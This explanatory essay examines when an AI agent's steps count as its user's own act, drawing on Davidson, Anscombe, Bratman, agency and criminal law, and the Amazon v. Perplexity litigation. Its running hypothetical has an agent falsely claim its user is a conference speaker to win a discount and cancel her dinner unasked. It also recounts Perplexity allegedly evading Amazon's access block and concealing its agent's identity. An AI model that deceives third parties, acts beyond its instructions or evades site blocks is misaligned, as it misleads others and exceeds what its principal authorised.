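# When an AI agent's action counts as the user's action

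## What it means for an act to count as someone's own

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card. Its user is the person or organisation that sets the goal and lets the software run. The user usually specifies the result and leaves the method to the software, so the software takes steps that the user never chose and may never learn about. When one of those steps buys something, makes a promise or does harm, it is unclear whether the user has done so or only has to deal with the results. Philosophers of action and lawyers have long asked the same question about people who act through other people and through machines, and most of the distinctions in the debate about AI agents come from their work.

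An AI agent usually works in a loop. The user types an instruction, and the software passes it to the model with a list of available tools. The model produces a plan, which is a list of smaller goals, and then a request to use one tool, such as a search for flights on a certain date. The software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which produces the next request, until the goal is reached or the attempts run out. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, give the example of a traveller who hands over the planning of a whole trip, including the choice of lodgings and vehicles. They also explain that instructions tend to have gaps because it is impractical to foresee every situation and write it into the task. Even the same prompt can lead to different behaviour on different trials. The user sets the goal and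 perhaps a limit or two, and the software makes most of the choices about how to reach it.

Suppose Mara tells her AI agent to get her to a conference in Lisbon for under 900 euros. She gives it her payment card and access to her email, and goes to bed. By morning the agent has (a) booked a flight for 640 euros, (b) accepted the airline's terms, (c) cancelled a dinner that clashed with the trip and (d) falsely told the organisers that she is a speaker, to get a discount. Which of these are her acts?

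### Authorship, answerability and binding effect

Someone who asks whether a step counts as Mara's act may be asking one of three things. The first is about authorship, or whether she did it. The second is whether she has to answer for it, by explaining, apologising, paying or taking the blame. The third is about its binding effect, or whether it changes her rights and duties in the way the act itself lays down, as signing a lease makes someone a tenant. The three answers are usually the same. Someone who buys a coat in a shop has done the buying, has to pay and owns the coat. But some familiar human cases show that it is a mistake to infer "she did it" from "she has to pay for it", though the inference is easy to make because the answers match so regularly.

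Parents can be liable for damage caused by an act that is not their own. The French statute *LOI no 2025-568 du 23 juin 2025* (2025) rewrote the Civil Code's rule on this. Parents are now liable *de plein droit*, meaning automatically and without proof that they did anything wrong, for damage their minor children cause, unless an administrative or judicial decision has placed the child with someone else. If a ten-year-old kicks a football through a neighbour's window, the parents must pay for the window, even though they did not kick the ball and the child did not make an agreement on their behalf. The statute treats the parents' own failings separately. An insurer that has covered the damage may demand up to 7,500 euros from a parent, but only if that parent has a final criminal conviction for neglecting parental duties in connection with the damage.

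A lawyer's signature can bind a client to a settlement she did not sign. In *Anghel v Utica Mutual Insurance Company* (2018), an insurer had refused to cover a flood from a burst pipe at Anghel's property. Her lawyer signed a settlement of the claim, and she later asked the courts to set it aside. New York's Appellate Division held that the settlement bound her. In New York, a written settlement binds a client if either the client or the lawyer has signed it, so it can end her lawsuit even if she never saw it. A representative has actual authority to do something when he reasonably believes, from what the client has said and done, that the client wants it done. The judges added that Anghel would have lost even if her lawyer had lacked this authority, because he had appeared to be entitled to settle for her.

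German law is more explicit about whose act such a signature is. It treats the declaration as the representative's own, although the principal is bound by it. Section 164 of the Civil Code, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's English translation, provides that a declaration a representative makes in the principal's name and within his powers takes effect "directly for and against the principal". Under section 166, when the legal result depends on what someone knew or was mistaken about, it is generally the representative's knowledge or mistake that counts.

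Someone can also be the author of an act without being morally responsible for it or having the authority to do it. A three-year-old who sweeps a vase off a table to see it break has broken it on purpose. We do not blame her as we would an adult because moral responsibility takes more than causing an outcome, and very young children generally lack the capacities it requires, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*. She also cannot transfer ownership of her father's watch by giving it to the boy next door.

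Mara might therefore owe the airline 640 euros no matter who made the booking. The friends she was going to have dinner with may be right to expect an apology from her rather than from software, but that wouldn't show that she cancelled on them.

### One event under several descriptions

Authorship has no written rules like those for debts and contracts. The most helpful idea comes from the philosophy of action, where an act is said to be intentional only *under a description*. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) gives the example of a man who moves his arm up and down to work a pump and so refills a house's water tank. Asked why he is moving his arm, he could say that he is pumping water, and asked why he is pumping water, he could say that he is replenishing the supply. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that each answer is often a further description of the same action,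 and that the series of questions brings out an order among the descriptions, from means to end. Other descriptions may be just as true but have no place in the series. For example, Oedipus's blow was intentional under the description "striking a man" but unintentional under the description "striking his father".

In an example from *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001), a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one act with four descriptions. The man's wish to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler, although the flipping and the alerting are the same event. Some philosophers instead count the alerting as a second action that the first one generates. On either view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* notes, alerting the prowler is something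 the man did.

Davidson proposes that an event is a person's act if he did it intentionally under at least one description of what he did. Suppose I tip out my cup. If I mean to spill the coffee, I spill it intentionally. If I believe the cup holds tea, spilling the coffee is still my act because I meant to empty the cup, but I don't spill the coffee intentionally. If the coffee spills because you jog my arm, the spilling is not my act.

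The test covers even unintended consequences of what someone does intentionally. Davidson imagines a naval officer who presses a button to summon a steward with a cup of tea, but instead fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*. Sinking the ship is something the officer did, because he pressed the button intentionally. It would not be if a wave had thrown him against the button. Davidson calls this the accordion effect, a name he takes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. Once someone has done one thing intentionally, we can extend the description of it to include one consequence after another, and each is something the person did.

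Mara's only intentional act that evening was sending an instruction. If the accordion effect extends through software as it does through a torpedo tube, then all four steps are further descriptions of her sending it. But in a footnote, Davidson considers a case with a second actor. Suppose Jones intentionally gets Smith to shoot Clifford, and Smith does so intentionally. Jones's action caused Clifford's death, and we may or may not want to say that Jones killed Clifford, but we certainly do not say that Jones *shot* him. When there is another actor in the chain, some descriptions of what happened no longer apply to the person who started it. (An actor here is anything that performs actions; philosophers say "agent", a word that now also names the software.) Much of the disagreement about AI agents is over whether Mara's software is more like the torpedo or more like Smith.

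### Intending a result and foreseeing it

The officer had no idea what his button would do, but users of AI agents often have some idea what their agents will do. They may therefore expect results that they don't aim at. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the standard illustration of two bomber pilots. One bombs civilians to break the enemy's will. The other bombs a military target, knowing that civilians nearby will die. Both may kill the same number with the same certainty, but the first intends the deaths as his means, and the second only foresees them. Anscombe remarked that nobody can do one thing to make another happen while accepting that it won't happen, which gives a way to distinguish intending a result from foreseeing it. If both pilots became convinced that their bombs would kill nobody, the first could no longer be dropping his in order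 to kill, while the second could carry on as before.

Foreseeing a result without intending it does not by itself excuse it. Defenders of the distinction hold that the second pilot still needs a proportionate reason and must keep the deaths as few as he can. In ordinary speech, a person can also do something intentionally that he only foresees. In a variant of Anscombe's story, the man at the pump works for pay and learns partway through that the water is poisoned. If he goes on pumping, then according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) he poisons the household intentionally, even though he neither intends nor wants them to come to harm. So "she did not intend it" and "she did not do it intentionally" are different defences, and Mara might have the first without the second. If her AI agent had bluffed to get discounts on her last two trips, and she had noticed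 and set it running again, her position would be uncomfortably close to that of the man who knows about the poison.

The line between intending and foreseeing a result is disputed. Critics of the doctrine of double effect raise the problem of closeness: some harms are so closely tied to the chosen means that it is hard to believe the person did not intend them too. A user who typed "say whatever gets the discount" could hardly claim that she only foresaw a false statement. There is also reason to distrust our sense of when a result is intentional, because Joshua Knobe found that people are more willing to say someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of it. A reader's certainty that Mara did, or did not, deceive the organisers intentionally may come partly from what they think of the deceit.

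Sometimes a person neither intends nor foresees a result but should have foreseen it. *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching text from God and the Good Life, connects blame to the descriptions that fit an act. Someone who throws a baseball into the air may also be breaking a window, and before holding him responsible for the window, we need to ask whether he knew, or should have known, that "breaking a window" would describe what he was doing.

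### The four steps of the Lisbon trip

Booking the flight looks like Mara's act, because she wanted to get to Lisbon within a budget and the booking does that. It hardly matters that she had no particular flight in mind. Davidson observes that a want does not single out one action as its object. Someone who wants the light on can satisfy that want by turning it on in any of indefinitely many ways, and he does not choose every detail of how he does it. The fact that Mara was asleep and could not have said whether the booking had gone through does not seem to rule this out either. Davidson gives the example of a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies. He may be making them intentionally even though he knows only that he is trying.

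The message to the organisers looks different from the flight, but the difference cannot be that the message was unrelated to Mara's goal. The AI agent claimed that she was a speaker to get a discount, and it sought the discount to keep the trip under 900 euros, as she had asked. Repeatedly asking why the agent acted leads back to Mara's own purpose, as it does with the flight.

One difference is how the result comes about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* retells Davidson's story of a man who shoots at his enemy and misses widely, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man wanted the death and his shot caused it, but we hesitate to say that he killed his enemy intentionally. A promising repair is to require that the result come about more or less according to the person's plan. An ordinary plan for getting to Lisbon includes booking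 a flight but not posing as a speaker, even if Mara is glad of the money. The verb also matters, because Davidson counts lying among the things that nobody can do except intentionally. The accordion effect therefore cannot make Mara a liar just because she gave an instruction about travel costs. At most, it means that she misinformed the organisers unintentionally.

Both verdicts can still be challenged. A sceptic about the flight can reply that Mara sent a message and something else did the booking, as Smith did the shooting. Someone who wants to attribute the false claim to her can redescribe her plan as "get me there for under 900 euros, by whatever works", which the claim fits quite well. The two sides would argue about how broadly to describe what she intended. The remaining steps raise other problems. The airline needs to know whether anyone has agreed to its terms, but Mara has not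 read them and software clicked the box. She could have foreseen that a trip to Lisbon would make her miss the dinner, but missing it is different from sending the hosts a cancellation in her name.

There are five main views of such cases. The first is that the AI agent is a tool, and what it does is Mara's doing, as the sinking of the *Bismarck* was the officer's. The second is that it carries out her plan, so its steps are hers as far as they fill in what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls a partial plan, an intention that fixes an end and leaves the means for later. The third is that it is her authorised representative, roughly as the lawyer was Anghel's, and its acts count as hers within the authority she gave it. The fourth is that it is a separate actor that books, cancels and misleads on its own account, which may leave harms for which no person is to blame. The fifth, liability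 without authorship, is that Mara must answer for what the AI agent does, as French parents must for the broken window, whether or not any of it was her act.

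## The AI agent as the user's tool

On the simplest of the five views, Mara booked her flight in the same way that Davidson's naval officer sank the *Bismarck* by firing a torpedo. This view holds that only people act, and that an AI agent has no more purposes of its own than a torpedo has. It therefore rejects the sceptic's objection that something else did the booking, as Smith did the shooting, because Smith is a person and the software is not.

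The tool view can apply even to software that is complex and unpredictable. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It found its own targets, got into them by guessing passwords and exploiting flaws in common software, and spread much further than Morris wanted. A jury nevertheless convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law. The appeals court held that prosecutors had to show he meant to enter computers without authorisation, but not that he meant to damage them. So a program's actions can count as those of the person who released it, even when the program selects each step. An AI agent is far more versatile than the worm, but a defender of the tool view will say this only makes it a better tool.

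American agency law, which governs acting through representatives, treats ordinary software the same way. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, cites its rule that a program is an instrument of whoever uses it, since only persons can have rights and obligations. The view is also attractive in practice because, if only people act, nobody who profits from an AI agent can shift the blame to it. This is a reason to make Mara answer for what the software does, but it doesn't show that she did it. To show that, defenders of the tool view need an argument about where the software's purposes come from.

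### Borrowed purposes

Philosophers call the property of being about something *intentionality*. Beliefs, wishes and maps all have it, and intending to do something is only one example. John Searle illustrates the main distinction with thirst in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). A thirsty person really wants to drink. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" is also about thirst, but only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is derived from theirs. When we call a lawn thirsty, we are speaking figuratively, and the lawn has no intentionality. John Haugeland similarly separates original from derivative meaning in *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985).

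Searle had already treated the meaning of a computer's symbols as derived in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagines himself in a room, matching Chinese symbols according to an English rulebook so well that people outside take him for a Chinese speaker, though he understands no Chinese. He argues that a computer running a program is in the same position, and that any meaning its symbols seem to have is in the minds of the people who program and use it. He adds that we say an automatic door knows when to open because "our tools are extensions of our purposes". Haugeland was more willing to allow that some future machine might mean things on its own account, but he complained in 1979 that computers "don't give a damn". If the software's purposes come from people in this way, then whenever it does something for a purpose, some person must, it seems, be acting through it.

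Daniel Dennett rejects the contrast in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to carry and protect their hibernation capsule for four hundred years. Nobody can foresee what the robot will meet, so it has to find its own energy, deal with rival robots and set its own subsidiary goals. Some of these goals may lead it into century-long projects that don't help the sleeper, and another robot might even persuade it to abandon its mission. By Searle's standard, all the robot's purposes are still derived from the sleeper's. Richard Dawkins describes human bodies as survival machines that natural selection built to preserve genes, so Dennett concludes that human purposes are derived in the same way.

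Searle answers that natural selection has no mind and so has no purposes to give us. When we talk about what nature designed us for, we are only describing causes. Philosophers still disagree about this, but neither position gives the tool view enough support. If Dennett is right, our purposes come from natural selection, yet nobody thinks that Mara's trip to Lisbon was natural selection's action. So a thing can get its purposes from elsewhere and still act on its own account. Likewise, when another robot talked the sleeper's robot out of the mission, the sleeper did not abandon the mission herself.

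Suppose that Searle is right and that the evidence some researchers offer does not show that AI systems have intentions of their own. Then the software is not an actor. But an avalanche is not an actor either, and what it does is nobody's act, so defenders of the tool view still have to explain what connects the software's steps to Mara in particular.

### Whose purposes the software borrows

In the usual examples of derived meaning, the meaning does not come from the user. A blue line on a hiker's map means a river because mapmakers and map readers have agreed that it does, whatever the hiker uses the map for. If the map shows a bridge that does not exist, the mistake is the mapmaker's. Searle himself named programmers alongside users. The philosopher Deborah Johnson, in *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006), argued that when someone acts with a computer, the action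 involves the designer's intentionality as well as the user's and the system's own.

An AI agent has more sources than a map. Its model learned from text that millions of people wrote for their own purposes. The developer then trained the model further, rewarding some outputs and discouraging others. Developers usually also add standing instructions that the user never sees. Mara's sentence about Lisbon comes last, and it explains why the agent was looking for savings but not why it posed as a speaker. Another developer's agent might have responded to the same sentence by finding a cheaper fare and leaving the organisers alone. Mara's intentions would be the same in both cases, so the difference between lying and not lying cannot come from them.

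A defender of the tool view can reply that this is true of every tool. A warped saw cuts crookedly whoever holds it, and the crooked cut is still the carpenter's. That is right, but she made the crooked cut without meaning to, just as the officer caused the sinking without meaning to. The tool view can establish at most that the false message was Mara's in this same sense.

Johnson and Thomas Powers look for a closer tie in *Computers as Surrogate Agents* (2008). They compare a computer system to a lawyer or tax accountant who pursues a client's interests from the outside. A human surrogate also has interests of his own, such as his fee and reputation, and must keep them from interfering. A computer system has no interests of its own and pursues only those of others. Like an accountant, it can still serve the client's interests incompetently or break the rules that ought to constrain anyone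 in that role. Johnson and Powers think we can judge the system's conduct on this basis without supposing that it deserves blame as an accountant would.

This is already quite different from a torpedo. The comparison even counts against the tool view, because when an accountant falsifies a return without telling his client, we say that the accountant, not the client, falsified it. But Johnson and Powers suggest a useful way to check whose surrogate the software is. A shopping assistant that steered customers towards goods on which its developer earned commission would be working for the developer, whatever the customers believed.

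### Acting through a child or a deceived courier

The criminal law doctrine of innocent agency covers people who use other people as tools. The "agent" is a human being who is too young to be guilty or does not know what he is doing. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother gave her baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, saying that it was medicine and that the child should have a spoonful every night. The nurse saw no need for it and left it on the mantelpiece. The nurse's five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The judges upheld the mother's conviction for murder, although the poison had reached the baby in a way she had not planned.

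In *White v Ridley* (1978), the innocent party was an airline. White had sent a box of cannabis from Singapore to Australia as air freight. He got scared and tried to cancel the shipment, but the airline carried it anyway, and the High Court of Australia upheld his conviction for importing the drug. A user who tells an AI agent to stop, but too late to prevent the action, is in a similar position.

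These cases seem to favour the tool view. If someone can act through a human being, who might have refused, she can surely act through software. But both defendants intended the result. Under section 2.06 of the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, someone is guilty of what an innocent or irresponsible person does only if he causes that person's conduct with the state of mind that the offence requires. If the mother had believed that the bottle held medicine, the baby would have died in the same way, but she would not have been guilty of murder.

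Innocent agency therefore makes Mara a fraudster only if she meant the organisers to be deceived, or had whatever lesser state of mind the offence requires. If she did, leaving the wording to the software is no defence. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy applied the doctrine to AI in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), and noted that the person behind the machine may be its programmer or its user. He thought the doctrine unsuitable where a system arrives at the offence by itself.

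Whether a person can commit an offence through an intermediary also depends on the verb that defines the offence. In *Thornton v Mitchell* (1940), a bus conductor signalled to his driver that it was safe to reverse, and the bus hit two pedestrians. The magistrates acquitted the driver, who had relied on the signals, of careless driving. The High Court in London then quashed the conductor's conviction for assisting the offence, because there had been no offence to assist. The conductor may well have been careless, but he was not driving. A person can kill or import through an intermediary, but cannot drive through one. When a federal appeals court in the United States first ruled on AI agents and the anti-hacking law, it had to decide whether a person can "access" a computer through an intermediary.

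### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, which runs on the user's own computer like Google Chrome. It has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user on sites such as Amazon. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) reproduces the court's description of the process. When the user asks for an item, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and the user's browser carries them out.

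Amazon objected before and after Comet's release, and PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* recounts Amazon's allegations. On 19 August 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep the Assistant out of customers' accounts, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string, and Perplexity declined to use one that would reveal the Assistant. In an October letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) called this intentional evasion. It sued in November under the CFAA and the equivalent California statute.

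The CFAA applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in San Francisco, found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had done so. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data the agents had obtained.

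Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), about a company that let people manage their social media accounts in one place. Power had its users' permission to enter their Facebook accounts, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Power needed Facebook's permission too. Chesney reasoned that Amazon's customers likewise could not authorise Perplexity once Amazon had refused. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026) raises the counterargument that a website's terms perhaps should not override a customer's decision about who may act on her account. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported that two appeals judges had suspended Chesney's order by 17 March.

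ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) sets out how the two companies described the Assistant on appeal. Perplexity compared it to the browser feature that fills in a customer's address. It argued that its own computers had never entered Amazon's systems, because Amazon sent its pages to the customer's browser and Perplexity received only screenshots. Amazon replied that a passive browser feature does not get instructions from a company's servers on how to move around a shop, and that the Assistant's actions on those instructions were Perplexity's own actions.

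Judge Milan Smith, writing for a three-judge panel on 4 August 2026, sided with Perplexity. The statute applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which he took to mean a person, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court had defined access as entering a computer system or a part of one. Under that definition, the panel concluded, the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, "with the help of the Assistant". In the passages that Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* quotes, the judges accept that Perplexity receives screenshots and sends instructions, but deny that this amounts to gaining entry.

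Whether the user or Perplexity accessed Amazon depended on the system's architecture. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* stresses the finding that Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's, because everything went through the user's computer. In *Power Ventures*, the defendant's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook, and the judges had assumed without discussion that Power was accessing the site. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that the panel also compared the Assistant with a browser extension that merely collected data Facebook had already sent to users, and found that the Assistant appears to do more.

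The judges also doubted that Congress had meant to expose Perplexity's customers to criminal liability. The CFAA creates crimes as well as grounds for lawsuits, so if Perplexity had broken into Amazon's computers, customers who had the Assistant shop for them might have aided a crime. Courts read genuine ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the claim under California law failed for the same reason as the federal one. The state defines access more broadly, but the judges still asked which person was accessing the site or causing the access.

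The decision supports the tool view less than the phrase "a tool, not a person" suggests. The panel was interpreting the word "whoever", and the federal definition it cited covers individuals, partnerships and companies, including joint stock companies. That definition doesn't show which things have purposes of their own. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity, observes that the difficult questions about AI "intent" did not affect the result.

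Calling the Assistant a tool does not settle whose tool it was. Perplexity's servers had sent the instructions, so if the actor is whoever the instructions came from, the company has at least as good a claim to be the actor as the customer. The panel decided between them by asking whose computer was in contact with Amazon's. That test makes sense for the verb "access", which means entering, but it would be an odd way to decide in general whose action something is. Wu points out that AI agents increasingly run on their developers' machines, as OpenAI's ChatGPT agent does on a virtual computer of its own. Under the panel's test, two customers could make the same request and get the same toothpaste by the same clicks, yet one would have accessed the shop herself and a company would have accessed it for the other, because the second customer's agent ran on the company's machine.

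The judges limited their ruling to the meaning of "access" and the facts before them. They said they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs, and whether on other facts it might control the Assistant closely enough to be the one gaining access. Since this was an appeal against a preliminary injunction, they ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to win. As ZwillGen notes, they did not decide the question of authorisation or whether Amazon had suffered the $5,000 loss that a private CFAA claim requires.

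### What the customer may have to answer for

If an AI agent's visit to a site counts as the user's visit, the user may also be the one who lacks authorization. Techdirt welcomed the decision but warned that platforms hostile to AI agents now know to pursue users, and that a demand letter can work without a lawsuit. The panel said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could also bring hacking claims against users. Amazon had shown little interest in pursuing users. Its terms allow it to close the accounts of customers who send AI agents, but Wu found nothing in the record to suggest that it had closed the account of anyone using the Assistant.

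On the tool view, the customer visited Amazon herself, using software whose user-agent string did not properly identify it. She may have breached her contract, since a breach does not usually require bad intent. But it would be strange to say she was hiding anything from Amazon, because Perplexity chose the string and she had no reason to know about it.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and the case continued in the district court. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The August ruling depended on the facts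 then on record, so new evidence about how the Assistant reaches Amazon could reopen the question of who accesses the site.

The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta. People who sent Muse shopping there saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use, "to which our customers have agreed". Constantin observes that Amazon based both moves on contract law rather than hacking law. Against Muse, it invoked its contract with the customers, in effect telling them that the AI agent's visit broke their own agreement.

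### When the toolmaker becomes the actor

Copyright judges have faced a similar problem since the 1990s, because the company that runs a copying machine often isn't the one that starts the copying. They look for volitional conduct, meaning a deliberate act with a close enough connection to the copying. internetcases' *When the machine gets you in trouble* compares *Perplexity* with two copyright cases. In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), a user posted allegedly infringing texts to an online discussion group, and the computers of Netcom, an internet provider, copied them automatically. The court held that Netcom had not directly infringed, because the copying resulted from the user's conduct, not Netcom's.

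The Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014). Aereo let subscribers watch broadcast television over the internet, and its equipment transmitted a programme only when a subscriber selected it. The Court still held that Aereo itself was performing the programmes. A subscriber's selection caused the transmission as directly as the user's posting caused the copying in *Netcom*, so courts do not always treat a machine's action as the act of the person who started it.

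internetcases explains the different results by what each system was for. Copying was a by-product of running Netcom's general-purpose service, whereas Aereo had built its whole system to produce the retransmissions that broadcasters objected to. Comet looks more like Netcom, because a user can point it at any website. The difficulty is the update that Perplexity allegedly released to get past Amazon's barrier, since a company that modifies its product to defeat one particular restriction starts to resemble Aereo. The appeals judges left the dispute about the user-agent string unresolved. Techdirt defends Perplexity on the ground that browsers and privacy tools routinely leave out such identification. Wu adds that Amazon was blocking the customer's choice of software while her password remained valid.

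The comparison with *Aereo* may be weaker than it seems, because the majority relied heavily on Aereo's resemblance to cable television companies, which Congress had amended the Copyright Act to cover. That reasoning does not apply easily to other machines. Justice Scalia's dissent offers a more general test. He argued that a copy shop does not infringe when a customer photocopies a book, because the customer chooses what to copy, whereas a video-on-demand service chooses the films it offers. When a customer uses an AI agent to buy toothpaste, the customer chooses the product and perhaps a brand, while the developer's model chooses the search terms and the clicks. Under Scalia's test, the purchase might be the customer's act, while the searches and clicks leading to it were the developer's.

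Goldman also mentions *Cablevision*, in which the court held that customers who pressed a button to record programmes on the company's remote equipment made the copies themselves. But in another case he mentions, Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers grab scarce seats. As Goldman understands the facts, RMG also relayed the brokers' requests through many internet addresses to make them harder to block. He expects courts to look closely at what developers of AI agents do to help their users, and thinks that a developer who crosses an "undefined and currently invisible line" will legally count as the actor.

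Wu would ask whose task the AI agent was carrying out. If it was the user's, the developer should be presumed to share the user's right to enter the site. The developer would count as entering on its own behalf only if it used the visit for a project of its own. This test is close to Johnson and Powers's idea of a surrogate, and its advantage is that the result is the same whether the software runs on a laptop or a server.

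But an AI agent can work solely for its user and still do something the user would never have done. When Mara's agent posed as a speaker, it was running her errand, and she got the discount. Wu takes a limit from agency law, under which a user's rights extend only to acts necessary or incidental to her objective. Whether lying to the organisers is incidental to reaching Lisbon for under 900 euros depends on what Mara's plan already included, which can't be determined from facts about the tool.

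## The AI agent as executor of the user's plan

When Mara typed her instruction, her plan included a destination, a date and a budget, but not an airline or a time of day. Most plans start out incomplete. If I decide in March to visit my sister in June, I have a plan even though I don't yet know whether I will drive or take the train. When I buy a train ticket in May, I am carrying out the plan I made in March. On the executor view, an AI agent that buys the ticket for me is carrying out the same plan, so the purchase is still my act.

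The executor view is narrower than the tool view because it covers only the steps that fill in the user's plan. To assess it, we need to know what it is to have a plan with gaps and whether anyone but the planner can fill them.

### Plans with gaps

Davidson's early work treated an intention as a want combined with a belief. For example, I raise my arm because I want a cab and believe that raising my arm will get me one. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, argued that this leaves out how people decide in advance what they will do. Someone can rationally want to play basketball and to finish a paper today, even knowing there is no time for both. But it would be irrational for her to intend to do both, because a person's intentions have to fit together into a plan she could carry out.

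Bratman explains in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) why people make such plans instead of deciding everything at the last minute. Deliberation takes time, so it helps to do some of it beforehand, and people need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. His example is a traveller who intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The intention settles where he will be that night, so his wife can arrange to meet him, but it leaves open how he will get from his hotel to the airport.

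Two norms govern how the traveller fills in his plan. Strong consistency requires that he be able to carry out all his plans together if his beliefs are true. Means-end coherence requires him to settle on the means by the time he needs them. If he reaches Sunday evening without having thought about how to get to the airport, his plan is faulty even though it contains no contradiction. An afternoon limousine would get him there, but it conflicts with his existing plan to meet an old friend then. Bratman calls this constraint from existing plans a filter of admissibility. A cab and a bus after the meeting both pass the filter, and he can choose between them on speed and cost.

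Intentions also have to be fairly stable, or there would be no point in forming them early. Suppose someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds that the tickets cost more than he expected. He could reconsider, but that takes time and may upset other arrangements. He can reasonably go to the theatre anyway, even if he would have chosen the concert after comparing the two again.

### What the two bombers intend

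In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) uses these features of planning to separate what people intend from what they merely expect. He returns to the two bomber pilots, this time with schoolchildren as the civilians. Terror Bomber targets the school, while Strategic Bomber targets a munitions plant next to it. Strategic Bomber has worried a great deal about the children but decided that the military gain outweighs their deaths.

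The two pilots reason differently about the children's deaths. Terror Bomber has to work out how to bring them about, for example by finding out when the children are in school, and Strategic Bomber doesn't. Suppose each considers a troop movement that would be useful but would alarm the enemy into evacuating the school. Terror Bomber can't order it without giving up his plan, whereas Strategic Bomber can order it and be glad of the evacuation. If the children move to another building before the raid, Terror Bomber will change course to follow them, while Strategic Bomber will fly on to the plant. An intention therefore has three roles in a person's reasoning: he has to work out how to achieve what he intends, he can't adopt other intentions that conflict with it, and he keeps track of whether he is succeeding. The deaths have these roles in Terror Bomber's reasoning but not in Strategic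 Bomber's.

The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reprints the passage about the two pilots, in which Bratman says he is mainly interested in ordinary psychology and not in the moral principle. He also leaves open the possibility that one of the pilots, Strategic Bomber, kills the children intentionally.

Di Nucci, in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, objects that the story leaves out too much to support a moral distinction. If both pilots want to weaken the enemy, and both believe that either killing the children or destroying the plant would do so, it is hard to see why they should intend different things. Bratman allows that Strategic Bomber might have bombed the school if that had been his only option. Di Nucci sees this as a problem for the doctrine of double effect, because the doctrine would permit what Strategic Bomber does even if he was just as ready to kill the children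 on purpose. But Bratman's concession is useful for thinking about delegation, because being willing to do something is different from intending it. The fact that a user would have approved a step if asked does not show that she intended it.

Mara's intention to get to Lisbon plays all three roles. If her card fails, she will look for another way to pay. She will turn down invitations for the same days, and in the morning she will check that she has a ticket. She also expects the trip to tire her, but she won't look for ways to get tired, and she would happily take an upgrade that let her sleep.

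### Two targets and one reward

Mara had no intention about the particular flight that the AI agent booked. This would be a serious problem for the executor view if doing something intentionally required intending to do it. Bratman calls this requirement the Simple View, and he rejects it because of the following case.

An ambidextrous player plays two video games at once, one with each hand. In each game he steers a missile towards a target. Both games are difficult, and he doubts that he will hit either target. He also knows that he can't hit both, because the machines are linked and shut down if both targets are about to be hit. Hitting either one earns a reward, so he tries for both to improve his chances. He hits target 1 because of his skill, in just the way he was trying to.

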